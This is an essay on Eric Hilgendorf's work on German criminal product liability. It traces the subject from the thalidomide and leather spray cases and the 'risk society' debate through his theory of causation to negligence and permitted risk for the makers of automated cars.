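# Eric Hilgendorf on criminal product liability, from the 1993 book to autonomous machines

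## Criminal liability for dangerous products in Germany before 1993

Eric Hilgendorf (born 1960) is a German professor of criminal law and legal philosophy. He earned doctorates in philosophy and then law at Tübingen. His law thesis, published as a book in 1993, dealt with criminal product liability, which means punishing individuals in a company for deaths or injuries caused by its products, as distinct from liability for damages. Hilgendorf has held a chair at Würzburg since 2001 and founded a research centre for robot law there in 2010. He later sat on the German government's ethics commission on automated driving and the European Union's expert group on artificial intelligence. Throughout this work, he has asked at what point someone who made or ran a useful product has committed a crime when it injures someone.

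Two product scandals and a dispute among criminal lawyers had already given that question its form by the time he first wrote about it.

### Why there must be a guilty individual

A German court cannot convict a company of a crime. Rosenau (2014), in *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, traces this to the culpability principle (*Schuldprinzip*), which allows the state to punish only someone who is personally to blame and is based on the constitutional guarantee of human dignity. A company may have to pay a regulatory fine, but prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction over a faulty product must find a worker, engineer or director whose own conduct was at fault.

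Civil law does not have this difficulty, because the company itself owes the damages. Under the Product Liability Act of December 1989, it owes them for a defective product even if nobody was at fault. That rule does not apply to punishment. Gless, writing about Swiss law, which is close to German law on this point, explains in *Risiken und Nebenwirkungen einer strafrechtlichen Produkthaftung* that strict liability distributes the cost of a risk that perhaps no one could have recognised. It therefore gives criminal courts no standard of careful conduct to apply, and punishing people on that basis would amount to forbidding innovation. Fateh-Moghadam (2019) reaches the same conclusion in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* on the ground that punishment reaffirms a rule someone has broken, and a person who did only what was allowed has not broken a rule.

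The Criminal Code has no separate offence of making a dangerous product. Special statutes on medicines, food and chemicals punish the sale of certain goods, mostly without asking whether anyone came to harm. For actual deaths and injuries, prosecutors use the general offences, and since they can hardly ever prove intent, that usually means section 222 (negligent killing) or section 229 (negligent injury). Negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*) means causing a foreseeable and avoidable harm by breaching a duty of care, without intending it. A court takes the elements roughly in this order:

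1. Result. Someone has died or suffered damage to health. Without that, neither section applies, however careless the conduct.
2. Causation. Conduct is a cause if one cannot think it away without the result, in its concrete form, disappearing as well. Where the accused did nothing, the court adds the missing action in thought and asks whether the harm would then almost certainly have stayed away.
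3. Breach of duty. The yardstick is what a conscientious member of the same trade would have done in the same situation. The more dangerous a defect would be, the more care the maker owes.
4. Foreseeability. The harm must have been recognisable beforehand, at least in outline, and avoidable.
5. Link between breach and result. If careful conduct would have led to the same death, the breach does not count.
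6. Personal blame. This particular person, with his or her own knowledge and abilities, must have been able to see the danger and avoid it.

Two further ideas affect the third and fifth steps, and road traffic illustrates both. Suppose a driver with good brakes keeps to the speed limit and watches the road, but still hits and kills a child who runs out from between parked cars. The driving caused the death, and anyone could have foreseen in a general way that driving might kill someone. Yet the driver has committed no crime. Driving with this care is a permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger that the law accepts because the activity is useful and the people engaged in it take reasonable precautions.

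If the same driver speeds, the risk is no longer permitted, but a conviction still depends on whether the child would have survived at the lawful speed. If the child would have died anyway, the forbidden part of the risk played no role in the death. German lawyers treat both points as questions of objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*). Under this doctrine, a result counts as someone's doing only if that person created a risk the law disapproves of and that risk then came about in the result.

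The maker of a new chemical has no rule as definite as a posted speed limit. Gless notes that written rules of care will always have gaps where research is still advancing. Someone has to decide afterwards how much risk was permitted.

### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal put the sedative Contergan, which contained thalidomide, on the West German market on 1 October 1957. It was sold without prescription. The country had no uniform medicines act. Each manufacturer decided how to test a new substance, and nobody had to test for harm to unborn children. Isolated reports of side effects, mainly nerve damage, came in during 1958 and 1959, and their number grew over the next two years. Grünenthal did not add the side effects to the package information until 1961, and it withdrew the drug on 27 November of that year. Women who had taken it during pregnancy gave birth to children with severe malformations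 of the limbs. About 2,500 of these children were born in the Federal Republic, according to *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

The criminal investigation took six and a half years. In March 1967 the Aachen prosecutor charged nine directors and technicians in a 952-page indictment with 378 witnesses, as NZPA-Reuter's *Makers Of Thalidomide To Face Trial In May* reported. Seven men were on trial when proceedings opened on 27 May 1968. The Aachen Regional Court discontinued the case on 18 December 1970 without reaching a verdict. Arslan's *Grundfragen der strafrechtlichen Produkthaftung* (2010) summarises the court's reasons: an acquittal looked unlikely, but the long proceedings had put the accused under severe strain, they had promised voluntary payments from their own money,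 and there was no longer a public interest in continuing. A 1971 statute then replaced the victims' civil claims against Grünenthal and its staff with claims against a foundation, so no court ever ordered the company to pay damages.

The order discontinuing the proceedings nevertheless set out when a manufacturer must act on a suspected danger. The Aachen judges reasoned that every drug has harmful side effects, so whoever sells one creates a source of danger and must guard against it. Patients who know nothing of a suspicion cannot protect themselves. The manufacturer therefore has to bear the risk while science has neither confirmed nor refuted the suspicion, and must as a rule act on even a slight one. The judges found that Grünenthal had informed doctors and patients too late and inadequately after the first reports. They did not blame the company for its testing before 1957, since even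 proper tests would not necessarily have revealed the nerve damage.

Causation was harder to prove. Rosenau recounts that the experts found it plausible that thalidomide was the cause, but strict scientific proof remained in dispute. The judges thought they could settle the question by their own conviction on the evidence. The criminal lawyer Armin Kaufmann objected in 1971 that the existence of a causal law is part of the offence and must be objectively certain. If Kaufmann was right, judges cannot rely on their own conviction while scientists in the field still disagree. The trial court's order to drop the case could hardly settle that question for other German courts.

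### The leather spray judgment

Over the next two decades the criminal courts dealt with products case by case. The cases involved tyres, a toy pistol, and spoiled almond cake that a food wholesaler's manager had failed to recall. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, did not address the basic questions in a full-scale case until its *Lederspray-Urteil* (leather spray judgment) of 6 July 1990.

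The defendants ran a company that made shoe and leather care products, along with two subsidiaries that sold them. From late autumn 1980 customers reported breathing trouble, coughing, nausea, chills and fever after using the company's sprays. Doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Many went to hospital, some into intensive care, though most recovered fully after receiving cortisone. The company examined returned cans and found no manufacturing fault. It reversed a change in the amount of silicone oil, later removed the oil altogether, and went back to its former resin supplier, but the reports continued. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling certain sprays, then resumed a few days later after its own chemists had found nothing.

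On 12 May 1981 the four managing directors of the parent company held a special meeting solely to discuss the injuries. The head of the central laboratory told them that tests had shown no sign of toxicity and that there was no reason for a recall. He proposed outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a "real product fault" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries, once informed, adopted the decision for their own firms. More people fell ill. The recall began on 20 September 1983, after the Federal Health Office and a federal ministry had intervened.

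The Mainz Regional Court convicted four directors. It found negligence in up to four injuries before the meeting and dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, in 38 injuries after it, reasoning that the directors by then foresaw that further harm was possible and accepted it. Two directors received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months, one a suspended sentence of a year, and the fourth a fine. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld the convictions but corrected the number of offences. It acquitted the chemist, whom the regional court had fined for aiding the directors.

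Even by 1990, nobody had identified the toxic substance. To establish causation, the court held, it was enough that something in the spray had caused the injuries and that the trial court had ruled out every other explanation. The illnesses had run a very similar course, and animals exposed to the same formulas had developed comparable lung damage. The court's reasoning can be defended, since one can know that a mixture is harmful without knowing which component does the harm. But it depends on how thoroughly the trial court has excluded other explanations.

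The courts also had to explain why the directors had a duty to act on cans that had already left the factory. The Mainz court had relied on the product monitoring duty of civil law, which requires a manufacturer to watch a product after sale and to warn, repair or recall when dangers appear. The federal judges were wary of adopting civil duties unexamined and relied instead on the criminal law rule that whoever creates a danger in breach of duty must avert the harm. They added that the sale need not have been careless at the time. It was enough that the law disapproved of the resulting danger, and blame became relevant later, with the failure to recall. Permitted risk was no defence, because there were too many injuries for the cans to be mere "outliers", the occasional bad items that even sound mass production cannot wholly avoid.

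The criminal law scholar Bernd Schünemann had argued that a manufacturer's responsibility ends when the goods leave its control. The judges answered that the manufacturer receives the damage reports, that dealers and customers listen to it, and that a recall is itself a means of control. They also held that the cost of a recall did not excuse the directors, because lives were at risk and sprays made up only 6 to 8 per cent of the parent company's turnover. They left open whether cost could be an excuse where the harm was trivial and a recall would ruin the firm.

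The remaining question was whether each director's failure to act had caused the injuries. The judges held that all the directors were responsible in a crisis affecting the whole company, even though they had divided the business among themselves. No director could order a recall alone, so each had only to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a joint decision. None had tried. Yet each could argue that the others would have outvoted him, so his vote for a recall would have changed nothing. For the 38 later injuries, the judges resolved this by treating the directors as joint perpetrators, each answerable for the omissions of all, because they had decided together not to act. No such decision covered the earlier, negligent cases. For these, the judges held that each director's failure to press for a recall was a cause in combination with the failures of the others. Otherwise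 any director could escape liability by pointing to colleagues who had also done nothing, which the judges said obviously could not be right.

This is a good reason to want liability, but a weaker reason to find causation. The judges compared the case with one in which several people's separate acts cause harm only when taken together. In the plainest example, the harm would not occur if any one act were missing, whereas a single vote against a solid majority would not change the outcome. Hilgendorf took up this problem in his work on causation.

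### The risk society and its critics

While these cases were going through the courts, the sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risikogesellschaft* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. The book describes a "risk society" shaped by the dangers that its own technology and industry produce. Beck argued that industrial society, which had earlier fought over the distribution of wealth, now also had to distribute the hazards that arise as side effects of producing it, such as radiation and chemical pollution. These hazards cross borders and class lines, and people often cannot see or smell them. So many firms, authorities and consumers contribute to them that nobody seems to have caused them. Beck called this "organised irresponsibility" and held the law largely to blame for it, though he also placed hopes in the law.

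Many criminal lawyers who adopted the term around 1990 drew a different lesson. Winfried Hassemer in Frankfurt described a "modern" criminal law that responded to the problems of the risk society and, in doing so, threatened the discipline's inherited principles. On this view, punishment is the harshest thing a state does to its citizens and is tolerable only as a last resort against serious violations, with harm, cause and blame all proved. Governments that face large and diffuse dangers start to use it as another means of prevention. They favour the abstract endangerment offence, which punishes conduct for being typically dangerous whether or not anyone is hurt. Because the offence requires no injury, prosecutors need not prove what caused one, and the accused loses the basis for a defence. Hassemer doubted that this made people any safer. In his 1991 book on social insecurity, Felix Herzog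 attacked the same move towards punishing conduct before harm occurs, which he saw as an attempt to provide for citizens' security through criminal law. Urs Kindhäuser, who had developed a theory of endangerment offences, warned in 1992 of the dangers of criminal law in the risk society.

The fullest treatment came from Prittwitz (1993), in *Strafrecht und Risiko*, who held that criminal law and criminal policy had fallen into crisis. Prittwitz did not want to abolish criminal law or the idea that punishment should serve a purpose, but objected that a criminal law of risk tends to turn misfortunes into wrongs, and used social psychology to explain how. Observers assign more responsibility for an outcome the worse it is, and once it has happened, it seems to have been inevitable. They also attribute to a person's character what that person attributes to circumstances. All three biases can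 affect anyone who has to judge in 1990 what a director should have foreseen in 1981.

An obvious reply, which Prittwitz also considers, is that criminal law has always been about risk, and this is certainly true of negligence. Günter Stratenwerth raised a more basic objection at a conference of criminal law teachers in Basel in 1993. He argued that criminal law could not protect only the interests of individuals when the future of later generations was at stake.

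The critics' worry fits the leather spray case only in part. People had ended up in intensive care, and the company had known of such cases for months, so the directors were not convicted for abstract danger. The worry applies better to the judges' reasoning. They did not require the poison to be identified, they imposed a duty that did not depend on a careless sale, and they counted a director's inaction as a cause even if the other directors would have blocked a recall anyway. Rosenau, who does not oppose this case law, concludes that under these rules one can hardly imagine a product defect for which no one could be held criminally responsible.

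In a preface dated October 1992, Prittwitz drew special attention to Kindhäuser's essay and Hilgendorf's then unpublished Tübingen dissertation, both of which had come too late for a full discussion in the book.

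## Hilgendorf's 1993 book and his later work on causation

Hilgendorf's Tübingen thesis came out in 1993 as *Strafrechtliche Produzentenhaftung in der "Risikogesellschaft"* (criminal liability of producers in the "risk society"). The same year he published a seven-page companion article in the *Neue Zeitschrift für Strafrecht*, a criminal law journal, asking in its title whether there is a "criminal law of the risk society". His interest then narrowed to causation. His own list of publications, the *Veröffentlichungsliste* (2025), has five papers on the subject from 1994 to 1998, and no title from those years mentions the risk society.

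### What the book asked

Authors cite the book's opening pages for the claim that new risks severely test the law's traditional tools. They cite a passage some fifteen pages later to identify those risks as large-scale dangers from nuclear, chemical and genetic technology and from environmental damage. Around page 40, the book presents the view that criminal law can do little about such dangers and that society should remove their causes instead. It is unclear from the citations whether Hilgendorf held this view or only reported it. By page 120, he is discussing the problem of judges who formulate new causal regularities themselves. He still referred readers to those pages in 2002.

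Both 1993 titles put "risk society" in quotation marks. This may suggest that Hilgendorf was wary of basing criminal law on a sociologist's label, but it is only an inference from the punctuation.

Hilgendorf's clearest statement on whether product dangers call for new law came nine years after the book, in *Relación de causalidad e imputación objetiva* (Hilgendorf 2002). He wrote that the thalidomide, leather spray and wood preservative cases, along with a Spanish case about poisonous rapeseed oil, had severely tested the usual methods of attribution. The wording is close to what others cite from the first pages of the 1993 book. He thought it would be going too far to abandon these methods, but that some basic concepts, above all causation, needed further development. This is advice on how judges should apply existing offences, and he neither calls for new ones here nor rules them out.

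German practice has gone the same way. Contreras (2012), in *Normative Kriterien zur Bestimmung der Sorgfaltspflichten des Produzenten*, finds that the killing and injury offences dominate the German product cases. Section 314 of the Criminal Code comes close to a product offence, as it punishes marketing goods that contain harmful substances, whether or not anyone falls ill. It has little practical importance, according to Xu (2023), in *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a comparison of German, Japanese and Chinese law that began as a thesis under Hilgendorf's supervision. Xu adds that even such an offence does not remove the causation problem. The prosecutor no longer has to show that the product hurt a particular person, but a court still has to know that such a product can hurt people. A dispute over the effects of thalidomide would therefore arise under either type of offence.

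Winfried Hassemer proposed instead to shrink the criminal code to a core and deal with modern problems through an "intervention law", with weaker safeguards for the accused and milder sanctions. Klaus Lüderssen objected that thieves would still face punishment while well-off business and environmental offenders got off more lightly.

In 2002 Hilgendorf agreed with the critics on some points. He too insisted on proof that the accused caused the harm, denied that judges may invent causal laws, and distrusted formulas that make results reached by intuition look legitimate. He disagreed with Hassemer about the leather spray judgment, where he thought the critics demanded more proof than anyone could supply. The 2002 article does not show whether he took the same position in 1993.

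The book was read mainly as a contribution to the debate on risk. Fateh-Moghadam lists it beside the studies by Prittwitz and Herzog, and others credit Hilgendorf and Prittwitz with bringing Beck's term "risk society" into criminal law. The vocabulary has since shifted. Ibold (2024) starts from the risk society and moves on to an "innovation society". Hilgendorf still named Lothar Kuhlen's 1989 study as the fundamental work on criminal product liability itself.

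### Causation as a law-like connection

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct. Hilgendorf's main objection is that one must already know the answer to apply this test. Only someone who already knows that such sprays damage lungs can say whether the customers' lungs would have stayed healthy without the spray. The test also fails when another cause would have produced the same result. He concluded that it is at best a fallible tool for easy cases and does not define what a cause is.

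He took his replacement from Karl Engisch, who had proposed it in 1931, and from Armin Kaufmann, the critic of the thalidomide court. An act causes a result if the two are an instance of an empirical regularity. The court proceeds in two steps:

1. General causation. Do events of type A lead to results of type R, as a matter of experience?
2. Concrete causation. Was the conduct of the accused an event of type A, so that the case falls under the rule?

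The regularity may be deterministic (whenever A, then R) or probabilistic (if A, then sometimes, often or almost always R). Hilgendorf had argued in a 1995 article in the journal *JURA* that courts had always relied on probabilistic regularities without calling them that.

This lets him answer a common objection, that a criminal court may never settle for probability. He distinguishes how well established a scientific law is from how often the result follows according to that law. "Thalidomide considerably raises the probability of malformations" is a statement about probability that may be very well established, while "Everyone who takes this substance falls ill" allows no exceptions but may be a wild guess. He argues that the ban on convicting on mere probability concerns only how well established the scientific law is.

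The distinction is sound, but it helps more with the first step than with the second. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people develop a certain illness without using a product, and 30 in 1,000 develop it after using the product. Even if the causal law is beyond doubt, about 10 of the 30 sick users would have fallen ill anyway, and the judge cannot tell from the law which ones. To convict over one named patient, the judge needs further evidence that this patient was not among those 10.

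Product cases are hard for another reason, which Hilgendorf calls heterogeneous causation. Simple mechanics explains everything between pulling a trigger and the bullet's entry into a body. But a board meeting, a shop, a purchase and a chemical reaction connect a decision to make a spray with a customer's damaged lungs, and different kinds of regularity govern each link. In his example, A sells a dangerous product to B, B uses it, and B's daughter is injured. The chain runs through B's decision, and it is unclear how A can have caused that decision if the human will is free. Hilgendorf replies that offering a product raises the chance that someone will use it, and that one can describe such regularities in human behaviour without claiming that anything forced B to act.

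### Four votes against a recall

The leather spray directors raised a different problem, and Hilgendorf devoted an article to it in 1994. Suppose four directors vote on a recall, and three votes against are enough to block it. All four vote against, and customers go on using the product and fall ill. Without any one director's vote, three votes against would remain, so the recall would still fail and the customers would still fall ill. By this reasoning, no single director caused the illnesses, although the four together plainly did.

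For the later injuries, the Bundesgerichtshof had treated the directors as joint perpetrators, which allowed it to ask what would have happened without any of the four votes. Xu reports wide criticism of this approach, above all from the criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe. The approach requires a joint decision. Where several people have merely been careless at the same time, it helps only if the law recognises joint perpetration by negligence, which Puppe also rejects.

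Hilgendorf counts the doctrine of the "result in its concrete form", on which he wrote a separate article in 1995, among the tools that have failed in the new cases. The doctrine is another attempt to save the usual test, by describing the result in more detail. Without A's vote, the recall would have failed by 3 to 0 instead of 4 to 0, so in that sense the vote made a difference. But the customers would have suffered the same lung damage either way.

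Hilgendorf's own solution begins by no longer using the thinking-away test to define causation. A law-like connection can hold even if another sufficient cause was available. The following application to the vote is a reconstruction based on his 2002 account, not a report of the 1994 article's wording. Whenever at least three directors vote against a recall, no recall takes place. Four voted against it, so this rule explains why the cans stayed in the shops, even though three votes would have been enough.

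A gap remains because the rule concerns three votes and A cast only one. A theory that Xu discusses for committee decisions can close it. Under this theory, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result, even if other sets would also have sufficed. The four directors form four groups of three: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Each group had just enough votes to block the recall. A belongs to three of these groups, as does each of the others. A fifth director who had voted for the recall would belong to none.

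This is a better reason for finding causation than the court's remark that no director should escape liability by pointing to the others, but it works best for votes actually cast. A director who never called for a meeting cast no vote that could be part of a group. To establish what the inaction caused, one has to ask what a demand for a recall would have achieved, which is the question the directors wanted to ask.

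### Wood preservatives and unsettled science

In 1995 the Bundesgerichtshof had to decide how far a criminal court may go in finding causation when scientists disagree. The case concerned a wood preservative containing two biocides, pentachlorophenol and lindane. Twenty-nine people had suffered health damage after long exposure. The Frankfurt Regional Court imposed prison sentences on the managing directors for negligent bodily injury and negligent release of poisons. On appeal they argued that the court's finding on causation contradicted established scientific knowledge. The substances were undisputedly poisonous, but toxicologists disagreed about whether small amounts could injure people over a long period.

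According to Xu, the federal judges agreed with the Frankfurt court on this point. They relied on section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, under which judges decide by their free conviction on the evidence. It was enough that the preservative had, beyond doubt, contributed to the harm. The federal court thus sided with the thalidomide judges in their old dispute with Kaufmann.

The case is harder than the leather spray case because the experts could not agree on whether the dose could do any damage at all. In the leather spray case, the uncertainty was mostly about which ingredient did the damage. Hilgendorf also notes that the injuries made up a loose syndrome, with symptoms that varied from person to person.

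Hilgendorf classified the difficulties of proving causation in his 1998 contribution to a volume in honour of Theodor Lenckner, and returned to the same list in a 2002 article. In two of his replies to critics, he defends the courts. Critics of the leather spray judgment, including Hassemer and Puppe, had objected that the judges could not rule out some other substance as the cause. Hilgendorf answers that nobody can ever rule out every other factor, because human knowledge is limited, so a court has to make do with practical certainty. Critics had also demanded that courts identify the harmful component. He answers that one can divide any component further, down to the atoms and perhaps beyond, and that knowing the product was harmful is enough to hold its producer liable. As far as he knew, nobody had established exactly which substance in thalidomide caused the malformations.

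The second reply is convincing. The first shows that the critics' standard is impossible to meet, but it leaves open how many other explanations a court must exclude to reach practical certainty.

Neither reply deals with a dispute over the causal law itself. Hilgendorf would have judges defer to experts on that question, because law is not an empirical science. If the specialists say that no regularity exists, the judge must find that there was no causation. If they accept one, the judge must accept it too, even without following their methods. Where the specialists disagree, it should be enough in practice that most of the competent ones recognise the regularity as a possible causal law.

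The rule can be read in two ways, depending on what "possible" means. If it is enough that most toxicologists think low doses might be harmful, a judge can convict people on a hypothesis. If most of them must regard the causal law as established, the wood preservative judgment is difficult to defend, because it let judges form their own conviction while the experts were divided. Hilgendorf cites the judgment with approval on how precisely a court must describe the harmful product, but he does not say in the article whether it passes his own test for contested science. Contreras identifies proof of general causation as the common difficulty in the German and Spanish cases.

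### Does criminal law need objective attribution?

If so much depends on causation, objective attribution, the doctrine that German textbooks place after it, may be less necessary. The doctrine was originally meant to narrow the thinking-away test, under which almost everything counts as a cause, including the birth of the murderer. Hilgendorf observed in 2002 that it had hardly figured in fifteen years of German writing on criminal product liability, the field that he thought tested attribution most severely. The Bundesgerichtshof had not expressly used it in the leather spray or wood preservative judgments either. Hilgendorf pursued the same doubts in 2004 in an essay in honour of Ulrich Weber, titled in translation "What do we need objective attribution for?"

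Hilgendorf objects that the doctrine's formula, a disapproved risk that comes about in the result, is too vague to decide cases, and that the doctrine has become a catch-all for problems that nobody has solved elsewhere. He borrows a comparison from Bernd Schünemann, who supports the doctrine but likened it to a giant octopus with countless tentacles. Hilgendorf wants to return the cases to categories with clearer tests. Many of them involve freakish chains of events, which he treats as a matter of causation because a freak event is one that a probabilistic regularity makes very unlikely.

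Some cases are harder to treat this way. A customer injured by a product pours poison on the wound out of extreme carelessness, catches a deadly infection in hospital, or is murdered by someone who exploits the customer's weakness. None of this is beyond all experience, yet it seems wrong to blame the manufacturer for the death. Hilgendorf's reason is that punishment is supposed to deter, and there is no point in telling people to prevent what they cannot control. He calls such consequences "supervening" and admits that they are hard to distinguish from others. He is using the aim of prevention to limit punishment, whereas critics of risk-based criminal law feared that this aim would extend it.

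He proposes to deal with these cases through new grounds of justification, and also mentions permitted risk, an existing one. Justification fits the case of the murdered customer poorly, because it normally makes an act lawful, and a later murder does nothing to make the sale of a harmful product lawful. His alternative, a separate ground for excluding responsibility within the definition of the offence, fits better, though it looks rather like objective attribution with a different label. In any case, he did not want to abandon that doctrine. He returned to it in 2020 in an essay in honour of the Argentine criminal lawyer Marcelo Sancinetti. The title links the wrongful act with "causal attribution", and the subtitle presents the essay as a proposal for developing the doctrine further, which was already his declared aim in 2002.

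Schünemann defends the formula by arguing that one can make it precise by asking what the broken rule was for. A rule against selling harmful sprays is meant to prevent lung damage, not to protect people from murderers in hospitals. Hilgendorf concedes that this is the best method so far, but doubts that a rule's purpose is usually clear enough to settle a dispute.

Others, such as Corcoy (2015) in *Eficacia de la imputación "objetiva"*, reply that the classical criteria of causation are insufficient and that objective attribution solves both traditional and new cases. The doctrine has reached product liability in the Spanish-language literature, where Íñigo Corroza (2026), in *La responsabilidad penal del fabricante*, makes it the test for attributing harm to manufacturers. Its defenders have a point, because even if an empirical regularity shows that a product injures one user in a thousand,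 a court cannot determine from causal laws, however refined, whether the manufacturer was allowed to sell it.

Hilgendorf can accept this and still want the question dealt with elsewhere, and he is not the only sceptic. Haas (2016), in *La doctrina penal de la imputación objetiva*, offers what the subtitle calls a fundamental critique of the doctrine. Puppe (2021) agrees that the doctrine has so far been a collection of separate arguments, but tries to turn it into a system. Puppe starts from the causal link and then asks whether the breach of duty itself was a cause of the harm. This approach keeps the name that Hilgendorf distrusts but moves much of the doctrine's content to where he wanted it.

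## Negligence and permitted risk for the makers of automated cars

In 2013 Hilgendorf published a paper on criminal compliance, meaning the steps a company takes to keep its staff from committing crimes. His example was criminal product liability for "partly autonomous technical systems". His own list of publications shows that he came to the subject gradually. In 2011 he wrote about responsibility for innovations in food, and in 2012 he asked whether robots can act culpably. In 2015 he published a thirty-page survey, "Recht und autonome Maschinen" (law and autonomous machines), but he was still writing about ordinary criminal product liability and published a handbook chapter on it that year.

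### What carries over from products to machines

Commenting in the *Kriminalpolitische Zeitschrift* (2017) on a reform of traffic law, Hilgendorf calls the criminal responsibility of carmakers "strafrechtliche Produzentenhaftung" (criminal product liability), the phrase from the title of his 1993 book. He cites the offences of negligent killing and negligent injury, so the engineers of an automated car answer under the same general provisions as the makers of any other product. Hilgendorf (2017), in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, analyses responsibility as a relation in which a person answers for an event under a rule. He concludes that only persons can bear it, so the car cannot take the engineers' place.

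Brian Valerius, who wrote a criminal law textbook with Hilgendorf, sets out the makers' duties in the same volume. A manufacturer must design the product safely, build it without faults, instruct its users, and monitor it after sale and recall it if necessary. Valerius writes that the maker of an automated car might breach these duties through an avoidable programming error that makes the car react wrongly, or through protection so weak that hackers can take control. He takes the duties from civil law and quotes a remark in the leather spray judgment that there is much to be said for using them in criminal law too. The remark gives him little support, because the judges did not base the duty to recall the sprays on civil law.

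For Hilgendorf, the main change is that engineers have to decide in advance what drivers used to do by reflex. A driver about to crash can hardly take in the situation, let alone choose, which is one reason lawyers had seldom analysed such moments. Collision-avoidance software has to contain a rule for them. Hilgendorf calls this a compulsion to make things explicit (*Explikationszwang*). Once people can break a process down and control it, they become responsible for it, and they cannot escape this responsibility by leaving the system out or letting it choose at random.

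The time available for a decision also affects the negligence test. A court can excuse a driver's bad decision because the driver had only half a second to make it, but an engineer who spent months on the same decision can't be excused for that reason.

In *Automatisiertes Fahren als juristische Herausforderung*, a lecture at Würzburg, Hilgendorf (2015) added that when cars exchange data with each other and with outside services, the cause of an accident is harder to find and the cars are easier to sabotage. He also described a "control dilemma", in which a car may be technically able to drive itself while the law still requires the driver to watch it. For criminal liability, he thought the core problem was determining when someone has breached a duty of care.

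### The 2017 road traffic reform

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, did not answer that question for manufacturers when it amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017. Its transport committee heard Hilgendorf as an expert before the amendment came into force on 21 June. The amendment allows drivers to use highly or fully automated functions only "as intended", and the manufacturer determines what that means. If a system is meant for motorways, the driver may not switch it on elsewhere. The driver must take over without delay when the system asks, or when it is obvious that the conditions for its use no longer exist.

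The amendment also lists what such a car must be able to do: obey the traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, recognise when the driver has to take over, and signal this in good time. Hilgendorf points out that this list is a definition, so a car that lacks one of these abilities is not illegal for that reason, but the new provisions do not apply to it. Gelowicz (2018), in *Autos verklagen?*, a trade magazine report on Hilgendorf's work, gives the example of systems that could not detect an emergency siren and so fell outside the definition.

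Hilgendorf welcomed the reform as a "small solution". He argued that parliament was right to proceed step by step because nobody could yet foresee the effects of digital technology. The draft he had submitted in 2015 to the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a conference on traffic law, was even shorter. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, wanted a more precise definition of intended use and asked which of the manufacturer's statements a driver could rely on. Hilgendorf replied that lawyers had long worked with the term, and that a better one was hard to imagine while many future functions were unknown.

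A newspaper had attacked the bill for making the driver liable in place of the manufacturer. In KriPoZ, Hilgendorf called this criticism misleading. The registered keeper of a car still owes compensation regardless of fault, compulsory insurance backs the claim, and the manufacturer's civil and criminal liability is unchanged.

He is right about the text of the law. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecutor can now cite a driver's written duty to take over, while there is no comparable provision for the engineer. Hilgendorf thinks the driver's duties mostly clarify existing law, but he also told Gelowicz that it is hard to draw the line, for example in light snowfall, and he expected disputes between injured people, drivers and manufacturers.

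### The argument from permitted risk

"Accidents are unavoidable," Hilgendorf said in the same interview. Suppose a company sells a million automated cars and expects errors in the system to cause one death a year for every 100,000 cars. It can foresee about ten deaths a year, though not who will die, and it could avoid them by selling no cars. If that were enough for negligence, the managers of every car company, including those that make ordinary cars, would be guilty of negligent killing.

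The comparison with the leather spray directors is uncomfortable because the courts held their foresight against them, and the carmaker foresees worse harm with greater certainty. If the law is to treat the two differently, the reason must be something other than what they foresaw.

Permitted risk provides one. Hilgendorf wrote an essay about it, "Moderne Technik und erlaubtes Risiko" (modern technology and permitted risk), which came out in 2018 and used automated driving as its example. The argument below is a reconstruction from his other statements of those years and from Valerius's account of the duty of care. It has three conditions:

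1. The product must benefit society. Hilgendorf expects collision avoidance systems to reduce the harm done on the roads considerably, although a car that swerves will sometimes hit someone it would otherwise have missed. He compares them to seat belts and airbags, which also save many lives and occasionally cost one.
2. The manufacturer must have done everything reasonable to reduce the danger. Valerius measures this by the state of science and technology at the time the company installed the software or safeguard in question, so later discoveries do not make earlier work careless.
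3. The manufacturer must keep watching. When knowledge advances or accident reports come in, a design that was careful when the car was sold may have to be changed or recalled.

If all three conditions are met, selling the cars is not negligent, even though the company knew that people would die. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend took a similar position in a 2016 article on self-driving cars. They accepted that foreseeable harm alone could support a charge of negligence, but because robots benefit society, they wanted to punish operators only for failing to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

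The same conditions prevent the leather spray directors from relying on permitted risk, because they kept selling a product of modest benefit after reports of injuries had come in.

Lawyers disagree about where permitted risk belongs in the analysis of a crime. Some treat it as a limit on the duty of care, so that a manufacturer who meets the conditions has not been careless. Others treat it as a justification, meaning that the manufacturer has done what the offence describes but had a right to do it. Hilgendorf's position is not entirely clear. In 2002 he mentioned permitted risk among the grounds of justification. In his 2015 lecture he asked whether it could limit the care required, in connection with sabotage and the liability of data providers. The 2018 essay appeared in a conference volume on unlawfulness, the heading under which German lawyers examine justifications.

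The first view is more convincing. Negligence already requires a breach of duty, so if the manufacturer took all the care the law demands, there is nothing left to justify. This view also suits Hilgendorf's doubts about objective attribution, because a court can examine the duty of care without that doctrine. But it does not remove the vagueness he complained of, since "permitted risk" and "disapproved risk" are defined by the same boundary.

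### Who decides which risk is permitted

The designer of a lane-keeping system, like the maker of a new chemical, may find no rule on how often the product may fail. The term "unregulated" permitted risk, from the subtitle of Özcan's *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge und strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, describes this problem well. Technical standards help only in part. Valerius explains that they record the state of the art, sometimes late, and do not bind a court. An engineer who followed them has some evidence of care but may still be convicted.

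Geisberger (2020), in *Offene Fragen im Kontext von automatisiertem Fahren und AI*, a lecture at Würzburg, discusses a 2019 paper by eleven car and technology companies. The companies admit that they cannot test every situation, such as each combination of sun angle and pedestrians' clothing, so a small risk of crashes will remain. They add that society has long accepted such residual risks with airbags and new medicines. Geisberger answers that nobody can calculate the risk of unknown situations from statistics, and considers these comparisons absurd. On this view, engineers who write standards for acceptable risk are deciding a question of law and democratic politics.

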